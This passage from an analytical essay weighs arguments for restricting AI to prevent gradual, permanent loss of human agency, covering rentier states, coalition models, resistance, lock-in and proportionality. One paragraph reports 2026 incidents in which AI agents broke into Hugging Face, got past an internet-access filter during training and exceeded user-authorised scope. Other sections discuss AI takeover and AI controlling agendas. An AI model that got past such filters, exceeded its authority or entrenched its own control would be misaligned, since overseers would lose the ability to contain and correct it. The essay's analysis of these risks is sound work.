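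Their most telling example is redistribution. If people lose their wages, a government can prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But this also makes the government less dependent on workers and households more dependent on the government. Suppose taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of all workers go on strike, the government loses about 6% of its income. If wages later provide only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 1%. Meanwhile, a typical household that used to get 15% of its income from the state might now get 80%, so the government could ruin it by stopping the payments.

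Governments may feel the pressure early. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on 26 tabletop games in which former officials, business leaders and other experts responded to imagined crises caused by very capable AI. The players expected income tax revenue to shrink just as demands on public spending surged. This is only their opinion, but a government in that position would look for other sources of money.

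People can depend on state payments and still keep their political influence, as Alaska shows. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected politicians' proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. In 2016, however, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. He abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. Although Alaskans depended on the dividend, they could still punish the governor for cutting it. Redistribution is much more dangerous where elections no longer decide who governs, or where elected officials have no real power.

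### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) tried to make this kind of gradual loss of control measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

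Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority. Any three of them can decide a vote, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions, all entirely human. People could lose influence through what Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement, in which software replaces some of the five, or through AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the committee. If four systems join, a majority is five votes out of nine, and only one of the 126 minimal winning coalitions is entirely human. If the systems vote together, they need just one person on their side, while the people can outvote them only by being unanimous. If two more systems join, the people cannot win on their own even when they all agree, although each of them still has a vote.

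Agenda control doesn't require an AI system to have a vote at all. Suppose three people are choosing between a road, a school and a hospital:

- Ann ranks them road, school, hospital.
- Ben ranks them school, hospital, road.
- Cleo ranks them hospital, road, school.

Two of the three voters prefer the road to the school, two prefer the school to the hospital, and two prefer the hospital to the road. A system that puts the options to the vote in pairs can get any result it is set to produce. To get the road, it has them choose first between the school and the hospital. The school wins and then loses to the road. Everyone has voted freely and seen every option, but the order of the votes determined the result. An AI that could also leave options out would have even more control.

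The model assumes that a decision belongs to an identifiable group and that an observer can tell which coalitions would actually prevail, which can be hard. If all five members of the original committee follow the advice of the same AI system, the rules still let any three of them decide, and an auditor who looked only at the rules would find nothing wrong. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview that RAND published in June 2026, Boudreaux suggested also looking at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task a system handles. Those figures would help show whether the members were making the decisions themselves.

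In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so nobody outside it can affect a result without its agreement. That coalition might consist of AI systems or a single human dictator, so its composition matters. The tipping point comes earlier, at what Moon and Boudreaux describe as a threshold beyond which people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing to reclaim their decisions. This threshold can't be calculated as a percentage from the mathematics, because a count of coalitions doesn't measure whether people could relearn what they have forgotten.

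Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might be unable to return from the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The first reason follows from the model if "every choice" includes the choice of rules. The other two are empirical claims that would need testing.

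### What oil states can tell us

The main real-world comparison for a state that no longer needs its people is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such states should be less democratic than others. Political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether they are.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether dependence on oil exports predicted how democratic a country would be five years later. He allowed for income, religion and how democratic the country already was. Countries that relied more on oil tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend generously, which reduces the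 demand for representation. They can also pay for larger security forces. Wealth from oil may also fail to bring the education and skilled jobs that usually accompany economic growth and help people to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons may mistake the effects of something else for the effects of oil, since a country with oil and a dictator might have had a dictator anyway. They therefore followed countries over time, using records that go back as far as 1800, and asked whether a country became less democratic as its reliance on oil and minerals grew. To estimate what would have happened without that reliance, they looked at how politics changed in countries in the same region with few such resources. They found no general harm to democracy, and many of their tests suggested a slight benefit.

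Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, split Haber and Menaldo's data by period. They accepted that oil may not have harmed democracy before the 1970s, but found that since about 1980 it has made dictatorships markedly less likely to become democracies. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries seizing control of their oil industries during the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken most of the profit, so rulers had lacked the money to do without their citizens.

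Splitting the data after someone else has found no effect is suspect, since a researcher who tries enough dates will find one that shows an effect. But the nationalisations were real events that give a reason for choosing that date. Oil revenue has probably helped dictators stay in power in recent decades, though the finding is less certain than its frequent use in discussions of AI suggests.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that collected those profits would become independent of its citizens, but it would also need those profits to pay everyone an income. If the companies kept the profits, the government might come to depend on the companies.

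The oil evidence also involves a different change from the one in the test case. It suggests that dictatorships with oil last longer, not that oil turns secure democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and remains one. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a loss of influence would last than that it would happen.

In another respect, the danger may be greater than it is in oil states, because their rulers still need some people. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports. The army declared itself neutral the following February, and the shah's government fell. A ruler whose oil wells and tanks ran on AI would not have needed the workers or the soldiers. No country has ever had such a ruler, so we can't tell from this comparison how much longer that government would last.

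### Would people fight back?

In all these accounts, each loss makes the next one easier. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the risk but leave out the feedback that would slow it when technology disrupts a society. He also says they treat people as onlookers. He expects AI to provoke organised opposition, perhaps with people whose livelihoods depend on AI in one bloc and people it has displaced in another.

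Jedlička also points out that people respond to a technology as they understand it, which may not match the facts. A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that destroys it. If the public blames AI for redundancies that resulted from bad management, people will be just as angry as if AI had caused them. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by people's expectations of advanced AI before it arrives. He doubts that the loss of influence would be global, because he thinks countries with different institutions will take different paths.

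Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They say that competitors will replace those who hold out, and that AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. But these are predictions, and Jedlička is right that the history of technology contains much conflict. His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

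He concedes that such revolts often had only a brief direct effect. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The indirect effect may have been larger. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found that places close to the Swing riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured extending the vote, which Parliament did in 1832. In that case disruption seems to have increased people's influence, which is the kind of feedback Jedlička finds missing.

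His precedents fit a painful transition much better than a painless one, though. The Luddites and the Swing rioters feared hunger, but the people in the test case are rich and healthy, and it is unclear what would make them protest. Comfortable people have sometimes fought for political power. Many leading campaigners for women's suffrage were well off, for example, but they could see that men had a vote they lacked. If everybody lost influence together, there would be no more privileged group to compare themselves with.

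Jedlička also appeals to reactance, a theory from social psychology which holds that people want a freedom more when they feel it being taken away. But they have to notice the loss to react to it, and they won't notice if an AI system leaves an option off the agenda.

People are therefore most likely to resist during the transition, when they are losing their jobs and influence but still have some of both. Generous payments could calm them. In 2011, as revolts spread across the Arab world, the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and jobs, hoping to calm his own people. So the policy that makes the loss painless may also remove the best warning that it is happening. A government that let people suffer to keep them alert would be monstrous, and redistribution need not remove the warning if people keep some other way of objecting.

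A simple calculation shows what is at stake between Jedlička and his opponents. Let h be people's influence, from 0 to 1, and suppose that AI removes 5% of what remains each year. People resist more when they have lost more, but they need influence to succeed, so let resistance restore g × h × (1 − h) a year, where g is its strength. The yearly change is then

g × h × (1 − h) − 0.05 × h

If g is 0.1, people's influence falls to one half and stays there, because resistance then restores as much as AI removes. If comfort lowers g below 0.05, influence falls towards zero. On these invented figures, people could fight back, as Jedlička says they would, and still lose half their influence. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues therefore works even if people resist, as long as the resistance is weak.

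The loss in this calculation is reversible, since people could recover if g rose again. But suppose resistance stops working once h drops below 0.1. If h had stabilised at one half and people then stopped resisting, it would fall below 0.1 in 32 years, so one contented generation would be enough to make the loss permanent for later generations. It is therefore crucial whether such a threshold exists.

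AI could also strengthen resistance. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI agents might help people detect manipulation and organise against companies and governments that overreach. This would raise g in the calculation, provided the agents worked for the people who used them.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides a gradual and permanent loss of control into three steps: people transfer important authority to AI, their real influence erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. A government might delegate widely to AI and keep its influence, or lose influence for fifty years and then regain it.

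Suppose widespread delegation is 90% likely, it leads to serious erosion in half of cases, and a fifth of those cases are beyond repair. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. Evidence that makes delegation certain raises this only to 10%, whereas evidence that doubles the chance that the damage is irreparable raises it to 18%. Most of the evidence people discuss, such as how many firms have adopted AI, concerns delegation, the step least in doubt.

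Erosion is harder to establish, and the experiments on doctors and programmers gave mixed results. MIT describes a mathematical model that suggests how it could happen on a larger scale. When people study a subject for their own purposes, they also add to shared knowledge. If an AI system gives them good enough answers, they study less and shared knowledge shrinks. In this model, modestly accurate AI can leave society better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and there can be a tipping point in the stock of shared knowledge. Researchers would still have to measure whether people behave as the model assumes.

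The last step, showing that the loss is permanent, needs a different kind of evidence. An advocate has to show that the means of recovery have gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a society's failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove that it never will.

Investigators can at least look for the means of recovering control. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the grid's control systems. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours. They could do so because the switches still worked manually and the engineers still knew how to use them. A grid operator that had removed the manual switches, or dismissed the last engineers who had ever used them, could not have done this. Investigators could examine hospitals, courts and ministries in the same way. If nearly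 all of them lacked the means of recovery, that would be strong evidence of lock-in.

Claims about a general threshold have much less support. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that institutions can't recover once their human capacity falls below a critical level, because rebuilding it would compete for money with AI systems that are already better at the work. In his simulation, institutions reach that level within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt the usual safeguards. The simulation is based on a theory that already includes the threshold, so the result can't confirm that real institutions have one.

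The most careful argument that a condition of society could last almost indefinitely comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They start from the reasons why regimes have always ended so far. Rulers die, their successors want something else, officials rebel or drift away from the founders' aims, and foreign enemies invade. AGI could remove each of these causes:

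- An institution could store its aims digitally in many copies and correct any errors, so that they would not change from one generation to the next.
- AI systems that shared those aims could staff it, and they would not grow old or plot against it.
- If the institution were powerful enough, no rival could overthrow it.

They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

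This is an argument about what would be technically possible, not a forecast that anyone will do it. It depends on people learning to build AI that reliably keeps the aims they give it, which nobody yet knows how to do. It also describes a deliberate act by a dominant power, whereas gradual disempowerment involves many companies and governments, none of which intends the result. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore show that lock-in is possible after AGI, but not that a slow, unplanned handover would produce it.

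Their argument also fits the three versions of the test case unevenly. In the served version, the reliability that would make an institution permanent could also keep it serving people permanently, so the danger would lie in the aims it started with. If a British government had fixed its aims permanently in 1830, it would have protected the property of slave owners, and later generations could not have changed those aims. The drifting version needs AI systems whose behaviour changes over time, which is the opposite of what Finnveden and his co-authors describe. Such systems could still exclude people permanently while everything else about them changed, just as one dynasty may replace another without the peasants ever gaining a say. But that requires a separate argument that no faction among the systems would ever find it useful to let people back in.

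Competing factions have sometimes given a share of power to people who had been excluded. In 1867 a Conservative government in Britain roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Both parties wanted the new voters' support, and employers needed their work. Competing AI systems would have the same reason to return power to people only if people still had something the systems needed.

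## Does the outcome depend on choices made now?

If people could never regain control after losing it, they would have to prevent the loss, which gives an advocate of restriction a reason to hurry. But a restriction is pointless if the loss will happen whatever anyone does, and premature if people could easily correct it later. Her argument therefore works only if there is a period in which choices make a large difference to the outcome, followed by one in which they make much less.

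She therefore has to compare acting now with acting later, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a law passed this year would cut the chance of a permanent loss by 10 percentage points. If passing it in ten years would still cut the chance by 9 points, waiting gives up one point of that reduction, and lawmakers will know far more by then. If passing it then would cut the chance by only 2 points, waiting gives up 8.

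In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why governments often miss the right moment to control a technology. While it is young, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. A painless loss of agency makes this worse, because people may not notice the harm even after it has happened. An essay in Social Europe compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, whose benefits come at once and whose side effects come much later. It recommends following Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. But Odysseus knew the Sirens were coming, and advocates of the catastrophe claim still have to show that a similar moment lies ahead.

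Parfit thought that people were living at "the hinge of history", a decisive period of a few centuries. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that our own time is very unlikely to be so influential. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replied that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous and criticised both of his arguments. The advocate can leave that dispute open. If engineers will flood a valley next year, this is the year for its villagers to object, even if it is an ordinary year for everyone else. Choices made now could likewise decide whether people lose their agency, even if our time is not unusually influential overall.

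### Is the future of AI already written?

Matthew Barnett, who defends a peaceful handover, also thinks people have little choice about the technology behind it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI will inevitably replace human workers altogether rather than just help them. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

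Barnett and his co-authors cite as part of their evidence that inventors keep making the same discoveries independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for making aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day. Barnett and his co-authors also point to societies that developed apart. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both peoples had irrigation, currency, street grids and tax officials.

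This is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Hall had not invented his process, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. It is weaker evidence about a decision by a whole society, because Hall and Héroult both lived in countries that let them experiment and sell the results. The arrival of a technology also doesn't settle what people do with it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through. The Aztecs and the Spanish also both had a monarch and a hereditary nobility, and most countries have since abolished theirs or taken away their power. Barnett and colleagues could reply that such institutions suited one stage of development and not the next, but they would then have to show that the next stage rules out human government.

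Barnett and colleagues expect people to fail to stop a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They accept that a technology with a close substitute is easier to restrain, which is how they explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States, where people could burn coal and gas instead. If so, much depends on what the advocate wants to restrict. Keeping AI out of the economy would be extremely expensive, but keeping a human say over a few major decisions might not be. Barnett and colleagues illustrate the advantage of full automation with cleaning. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. A parliament, however, passes only a few dozen laws in a typical year, so a country might lose little if its members spent a month debating each bill that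 AI drafted.

As a rough calculation, suppose that countries which automate everything grow by 10% a year, and that an equally rich country which requires human approval for major decisions grows by 9%. After 30 years it is still about 76% as rich as the others. A country that rejects AI altogether and grows by 3% is only about 14% as rich. Voters could probably accept the smaller gap, but the larger one would put their government under great pressure to adopt AI. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage requiring human approval would be, and in a war between automated armies it might be very large.

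In his reply, Kulveit objects that Barnett and his co-authors ignore the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. He admits that humanity is not very coordinated today, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose its own path. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless. An opponent can answer that learning to coordinate may take a century or more, while AI could automate most work within decades, so Kulveit's reply shows at most that the outcome is open.

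A 2023 comment by Barnett, which Kulveit quotes, is stronger evidence against the claim of inevitability. Barnett gave a probability of no more than 50% to his forecast of a handover that goes wrong, mainly because he thought people could use AI to foresee the danger and work out how to reduce it. If so, what people do in the meantime affects the outcome. Barnett has since said that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk of AI systems seizing power by force, but that claim covers only one measure and one danger.

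Barnett and colleagues also accept that people can delay a technology, and they clearly think timing matters, since they want cures that could extend billions of lives to arrive sooner. An advocate of restriction can agree that timing matters but want the technology to arrive later, so that people have longer to learn how to delegate safely. One reader of Kulveit's reply gave the example of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. It will certainly stop eventually, but the passengers care whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

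In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Drago dismisses the inevitability thesis as closer to faith than to law. He wants people to build an AI equivalent of renewable energy, powerful enough to compete but designed to keep the future human. His analogy fits the point about substitutes, since governments found it easier to close coal plants once wind and solar power were cheap. His proposal also gives the advocate something to support besides prohibition.

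### Technologies that people have limited

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning appears to be a counterexample. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. But countries gave up little by banning it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, few people wanted a clone, and a country that copied its best scientists would have to wait decades for them to grow up. For that reason, Barnett and colleagues think one generation of restraint is weak evidence about technologies with quick rewards. One of Kulveit's readers replied that a one-generation delay might be very useful for AI. Widespread disgust also helped the bans on cloning, and people may not feel disgust at a comfortable handover of control.

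Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test because nothing else can replace them, and they point out that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The record is better than that suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than four fifths since the 1980s, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments limited these weapons without giving them up, and they were sometimes lucky. They also had help that they would lack in preventing a gradual loss of human agency. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and inspectors can count missiles and visit enrichment plants. If ministers gradually stopped understanding what they signed,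 no comparable event would mark the change.

Encryption software, another of Barnett and colleagues' examples, is more like AI. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the software spread over the internet and the controls collapsed within five years. A ban on copying AI models might fail the same way. But a rule about which decisions a ministry may delegate governs the state's own conduct, so it works even if everyone has the models.

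In 2026 OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then paused training much more broadly (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

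These decisions show that a leading company can stop even with a lot of money at stake, but not that a whole industry would. OpenAI's rivals were free to carry on, and the August pause was short. Each decision also followed an incident or a failed test, and a painless loss of agency might produce neither. In the test case, the systems never exceed their authority because ministers keep extending it. A model that took over a country's laws in this way could therefore pass the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. To stop in time, somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as a failure when everyone is pleased with the results.

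### From one permission to the next

People who want to restrict an AI system that is useful in itself usually fear what it will lead to. This is a slippery slope argument. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) says that a slope exists whenever an acceptable decision now makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. Critics often reply that people can draw a line between the two decisions. Volokh thinks these critics should ask whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw it there.

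He agrees with the critics that merely shouting "slippery slope" deserves its bad reputation. An advocate has to say how one decision would lead to the next. Volokh's main illustration is the fear that a gun register would lead to the confiscation of guns, and each of his mechanisms has a counterpart for AI that drafts laws:

| Mechanism | Gun register | AI that drafts laws |
|---|---|---|
| Changed attitudes | People come to see owning a gun as a privilege | People come to see lawmaking as technical work |
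| Tolerance of small changes | Each new rule is too minor to fight | Each ministry's handover is too minor to report |
| Political momentum | Supporters of gun control look stronger after a win | Supporters of automation look stronger after a win |
| Political power | Fewer people own guns, so fewer vote to keep them | Fewer people draft laws, so fewer resist the next handover |
| Lower costs | Police know which houses to search | Ministries already have the files and software for the next system |

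In the gun case, Volokh finds lower costs a fairly plausible mechanism, along with a related legal one in which the register gives police grounds for a search. The others seem less likely to him. Different mechanisms may matter more for AI, so the advocate has to argue for each one she relies on.

Political power can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of all voters own handguns and oppose a ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against. The legislature then requires expensive safety training, fewer people buy guns, and owners fall to 40% of voters. Now 53% support the ban. Officials who draft laws are far too few to swing an election, but there are enough people whose work AI could do. Researchers could check whether these people oppose further automation more than others do, and whether their numbers are falling.

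Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glen Whitman emphasise in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) that in law and policy, one action usually leads to another through the reasons people give for the first. Suppose parliament lets AI set speed limits because it makes better decisions than officials do. The same reason may soon apply to hospital budgets and then to taxes, and anyone who accepted it once will need a new reason to oppose those steps. Parliament would have committed itself to much less if its reason had been that officials could check the results within a month.

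Volokh acknowledges that slippery slopes need far more empirical research. In one of his examples, a health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, was trying in 1993 to keep minors away from cigarette machines, and one of its officials denied that this was a slippery slope to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The first effort may have helped lead to the ban, but attitudes to smoking were changing across the country, so the ban might have come anyway.

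Opponents of restriction can use the same reasoning. A company may resist a mild disclosure duty because it expects a ban to follow. In the full version of his article, Volokh also warns that refusing the first step can cause the result people fear, for example through a backlash. If a government kept AI out of hospitals until the queues became unbearable, voters might accept a much larger handover than anyone first proposed. He suggests that firm constitutional limits can make small steps safer. If the constitution guaranteed that parliament could dismiss any AI system, people would have less reason to fear the first one.

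### A chain of five likely steps

Suppose parliament allows ministries to use AI to draft laws, and that a permanent loss of control would follow through five steps:

1. Most ministries adopt the system.
2. Officials stop checking its drafts closely.
3. They lose the skill of writing laws themselves.
4. Ministries close the posts and training courses that could restore the skill.
5. Nobody ever manages to rebuild them.

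If each of the five steps is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance of reaching the end is about 33%. Unlike the five points of the advocate's case, these steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The result is sensitive to small errors in the estimates, rising to 59% if each step is 90% likely and falling to 17% if each is 70% likely.

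But a single chain leaves out other routes to the same loss. Lobbyists might supply ministers with AI drafts, or party leaders might follow the same AI adviser. Suppose the other routes together have a 25% chance of producing the loss and are independent of the ministries' system. To find the total probability, we multiply the chance that the ministries' system doesn't produce the loss by the chance that the other routes don't, then subtract the result from one. This gives 1 − 0.67 × 0.75, or about 50%.

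Extra routes make the loss more likely, but they also make any one restriction less useful. The next table shows what would happen if parliament banned the ministries' system and thereby closed only that route:

| Chance of loss by other routes | Total chance if parliament allows the system | Total chance if parliament bans it | Share of the probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% | All |
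| 25% | 50% | 25% | About half |
| 60% | 73% | 60% | About 18% |

An advocate who lists more ways in which people could lose control strengthens her forecast (raising p in the decision rule) but weakens the case for this particular ban (lowering e). She could propose a broader restriction that addresses several of them, though it would probably have greater downsides.

### When no single product makes a difference

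A developer might accept all of this and still say that his product changes nothing. If a thousand products each take over a thousandth of a country's decisions, removing one of them leaves people almost as powerless as before. Feinberg's example of car exhaust raises the same problem, and philosophers disagree about what each contributor has done wrong.

Parfit devised an extreme case in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each used to have one victim, and each turned a switch a thousand times until the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns all thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

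Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that some of these acts must make a difference. If a thousand turns take a victim from comfort to agony, he must at some point report that he feels worse. A torturer who doesn't know which turn will cause that change risks causing it. Kagan gives the example of a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers have no effect, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds an average of one chicken to the butcher's orders. By this reasoning, a product with a one in 1,000 chance of removing the last means of recovery has an expected loss of a thousandth of the whole, which could still be large.

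In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such turning point, because the boundaries can be vague. A man can go bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she suggested that an act can help bring about a result without changing it, as long as the result could still fail to happen because too few such acts are done. On this view, launching a product might contribute to people's loss of control, but only if that loss was not yet certain.

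Both accounts apply to parts of the test case. Dismissing the last engineer who can run a power grid by hand is a turning point, but the public's understanding of politics may fade without one. A court deciding whether one company was liable would need to settle which account applies. A legislature mostly wouldn't, because its law covers all thousand products together, and everyone agrees that the thousand make a difference. But if the loss is worldwide, one small country's law might make as little difference as one product does within a country.

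### How long would the difference last?

Even a law that works may work only for a while. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to measure this. They consider some feature of the world, such as people's ability to govern themselves, and an event that affects it, such as a new law. Let V be the total value of the feature and T the time it lasts if the event happens, and let Δ mark the change that the event makes to each. Then:

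significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying the three gives ΔV, the value the event adds. Contingency is 1 if the feature would not have existed without the event, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long the feature lasts.

Suppose self-government is worth 1 unit a year and would last 50 years without the law. If the law extends it to 55 years, contingency is 5/55, or about 9%, and the law adds 5 units. If the law extends it to 200 years, contingency is 75% and the law adds 150 units. In these terms, Barnett and colleagues claim that contingency is low. A law with low contingency can still be valuable, because significance depends on what the extra years are worth. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which the value of the feature doubles each period, so later periods count for much more. The value of self-government might also grow over time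 if people's decisions had larger effects as technology became more powerful.

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether anyone can predictably make such differences last. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, which he takes to begin a thousand years from now. Sceptics may doubt that people have the power to improve that future, as Barnett and colleagues do, or that anyone knows enough to tell which actions would improve it. Someone who thinks an AI law is as likely to hasten a loss of control as to prevent it has the second doubt.

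Tarsney lists four conditions for making a lasting improvement. The better state has to be much better than the alternative, people have to be able to make it more likely, it has to last once they have it, and the alternative has to be one that would also have lasted. Advocates of restriction concentrate on the last condition when they warn of lock-in. But the third condition means that a society that avoids a handover has to keep avoiding it. If parliament refuses a handover in 2030 and a later parliament agrees to one in 2045, the refusal has delayed the handover by 15 years.

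Later events can cancel the effect of an earlier choice, because a society that refused a handover may still make one, and a society that made one may escape it. Thornley's *Summary* explains that, in Tarsney's models, the original choice stops adding value after the first such event because the state of the world no longer depends on it.

Suppose a society that has refused to hand over control has a 2% chance each year of doing so later, and a society that has handed it over has a 0.5% chance each year of regaining it. The expected difference between them shrinks by about 2.5% a year, so the refusal is worth about 1/0.025, or 40, years of self-government. If societies could never regain control, the refusal would be worth 50 years, so a permanent loss doesn't by itself make one refusal permanently valuable. If they could still regain it but the yearly chance of a later handover fell to 0.1%,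 the refusal would be worth about 167 years. In this example, making the refusal last adds far more to its value than making the handover irreversible.

Tarsney's own results are just as sensitive. He compares spending $1 million on research to prevent existential catastrophe from pandemics with spending it on public health. On his deliberately cautious assumptions, if humanity stays on Earth, the research does more good only if the yearly chance of a cancelling event is below roughly one in 100 million. If people settle other star systems, that threshold rises to a little above one in 10,000. Once he allows for uncertainty about such figures, the research looks much better, but partly because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

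Forty more years of self-government for a whole country might easily justify a modest law restricting AI, even if the law made no difference after that. But if an advocate's evidence supports only those forty years, she can't count the loss to every later generation as something the law would prevent.

### What an adequate causal link contains

An advocate who claims that a restriction now would help to prevent a permanent loss of agency should be able to do the following:

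1. Name the decision she wants to change and the result she fears, precisely enough for an observer to tell whether either has happened.
2. Give a mechanism for each step between them, supported by some observation.
3. Estimate the chance of the result with the restriction and without it, including other routes to the same end.
4. Say what other companies and countries would do if the restriction stopped one of them.
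5. Explain what acting now would achieve that acting in ten years would not.
6. Name a warning sign that people could detect even if nobody was suffering or complaining.
7. Explain why later governments would be unlikely to make the same handover anyway.
8. Ask whether the restriction could itself bring about the loss, through a backlash or by concentrating power.

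## Which restrictions could the argument justify?

An advocate may be able to do all this for a disclosure duty and not for a ban on advanced AI research. Courts in many countries compare such measures with a proportionality test, which asks four questions in order:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Would it help to achieve that aim?
3. Is there a milder measure that would do as well?
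4. Is the cost in balance with the gain?

In 1958 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this kind of reasoning to a Bavarian law that let officials refuse to license a new pharmacy if the area already had enough. Bavaria feared that fierce competition would tempt pharmacists to sell drugs carelessly. The Court accepted that public health was a legitimate aim but struck down the restriction because Bavaria could instead regulate how pharmacists sold drugs.

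Whether a restriction on AI has a legitimate aim depends on how its advocate describes that aim. Many liberals will object if the aim is to have contented people lead worthier lives, because they think the state should not pursue that. But even people who like AI government can accept the aim of keeping people able to change how they are governed, since they may change their minds. This second aim gives no reason to interfere in the recoverable version of the test case, where people could take back control but prefer not to.

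Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of intervention: measuring the loss of influence, preventing AI from gaining too much of it, strengthening human influence, and system-wide alignment. The last is research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people, so it doesn't yet give legislators anything to restrict. The other three roughly match the first three measures below. Kulveit and colleagues don't propose the fourth measure, a general pause.

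### Monitoring human influence

If people were losing influence without noticing, monitoring would give them a reason to act while they still could, though it would not itself stop any handover. To justify monitoring, an advocate needs only to give a plausible mechanism for this loss and show that the figures collected would measure influence.

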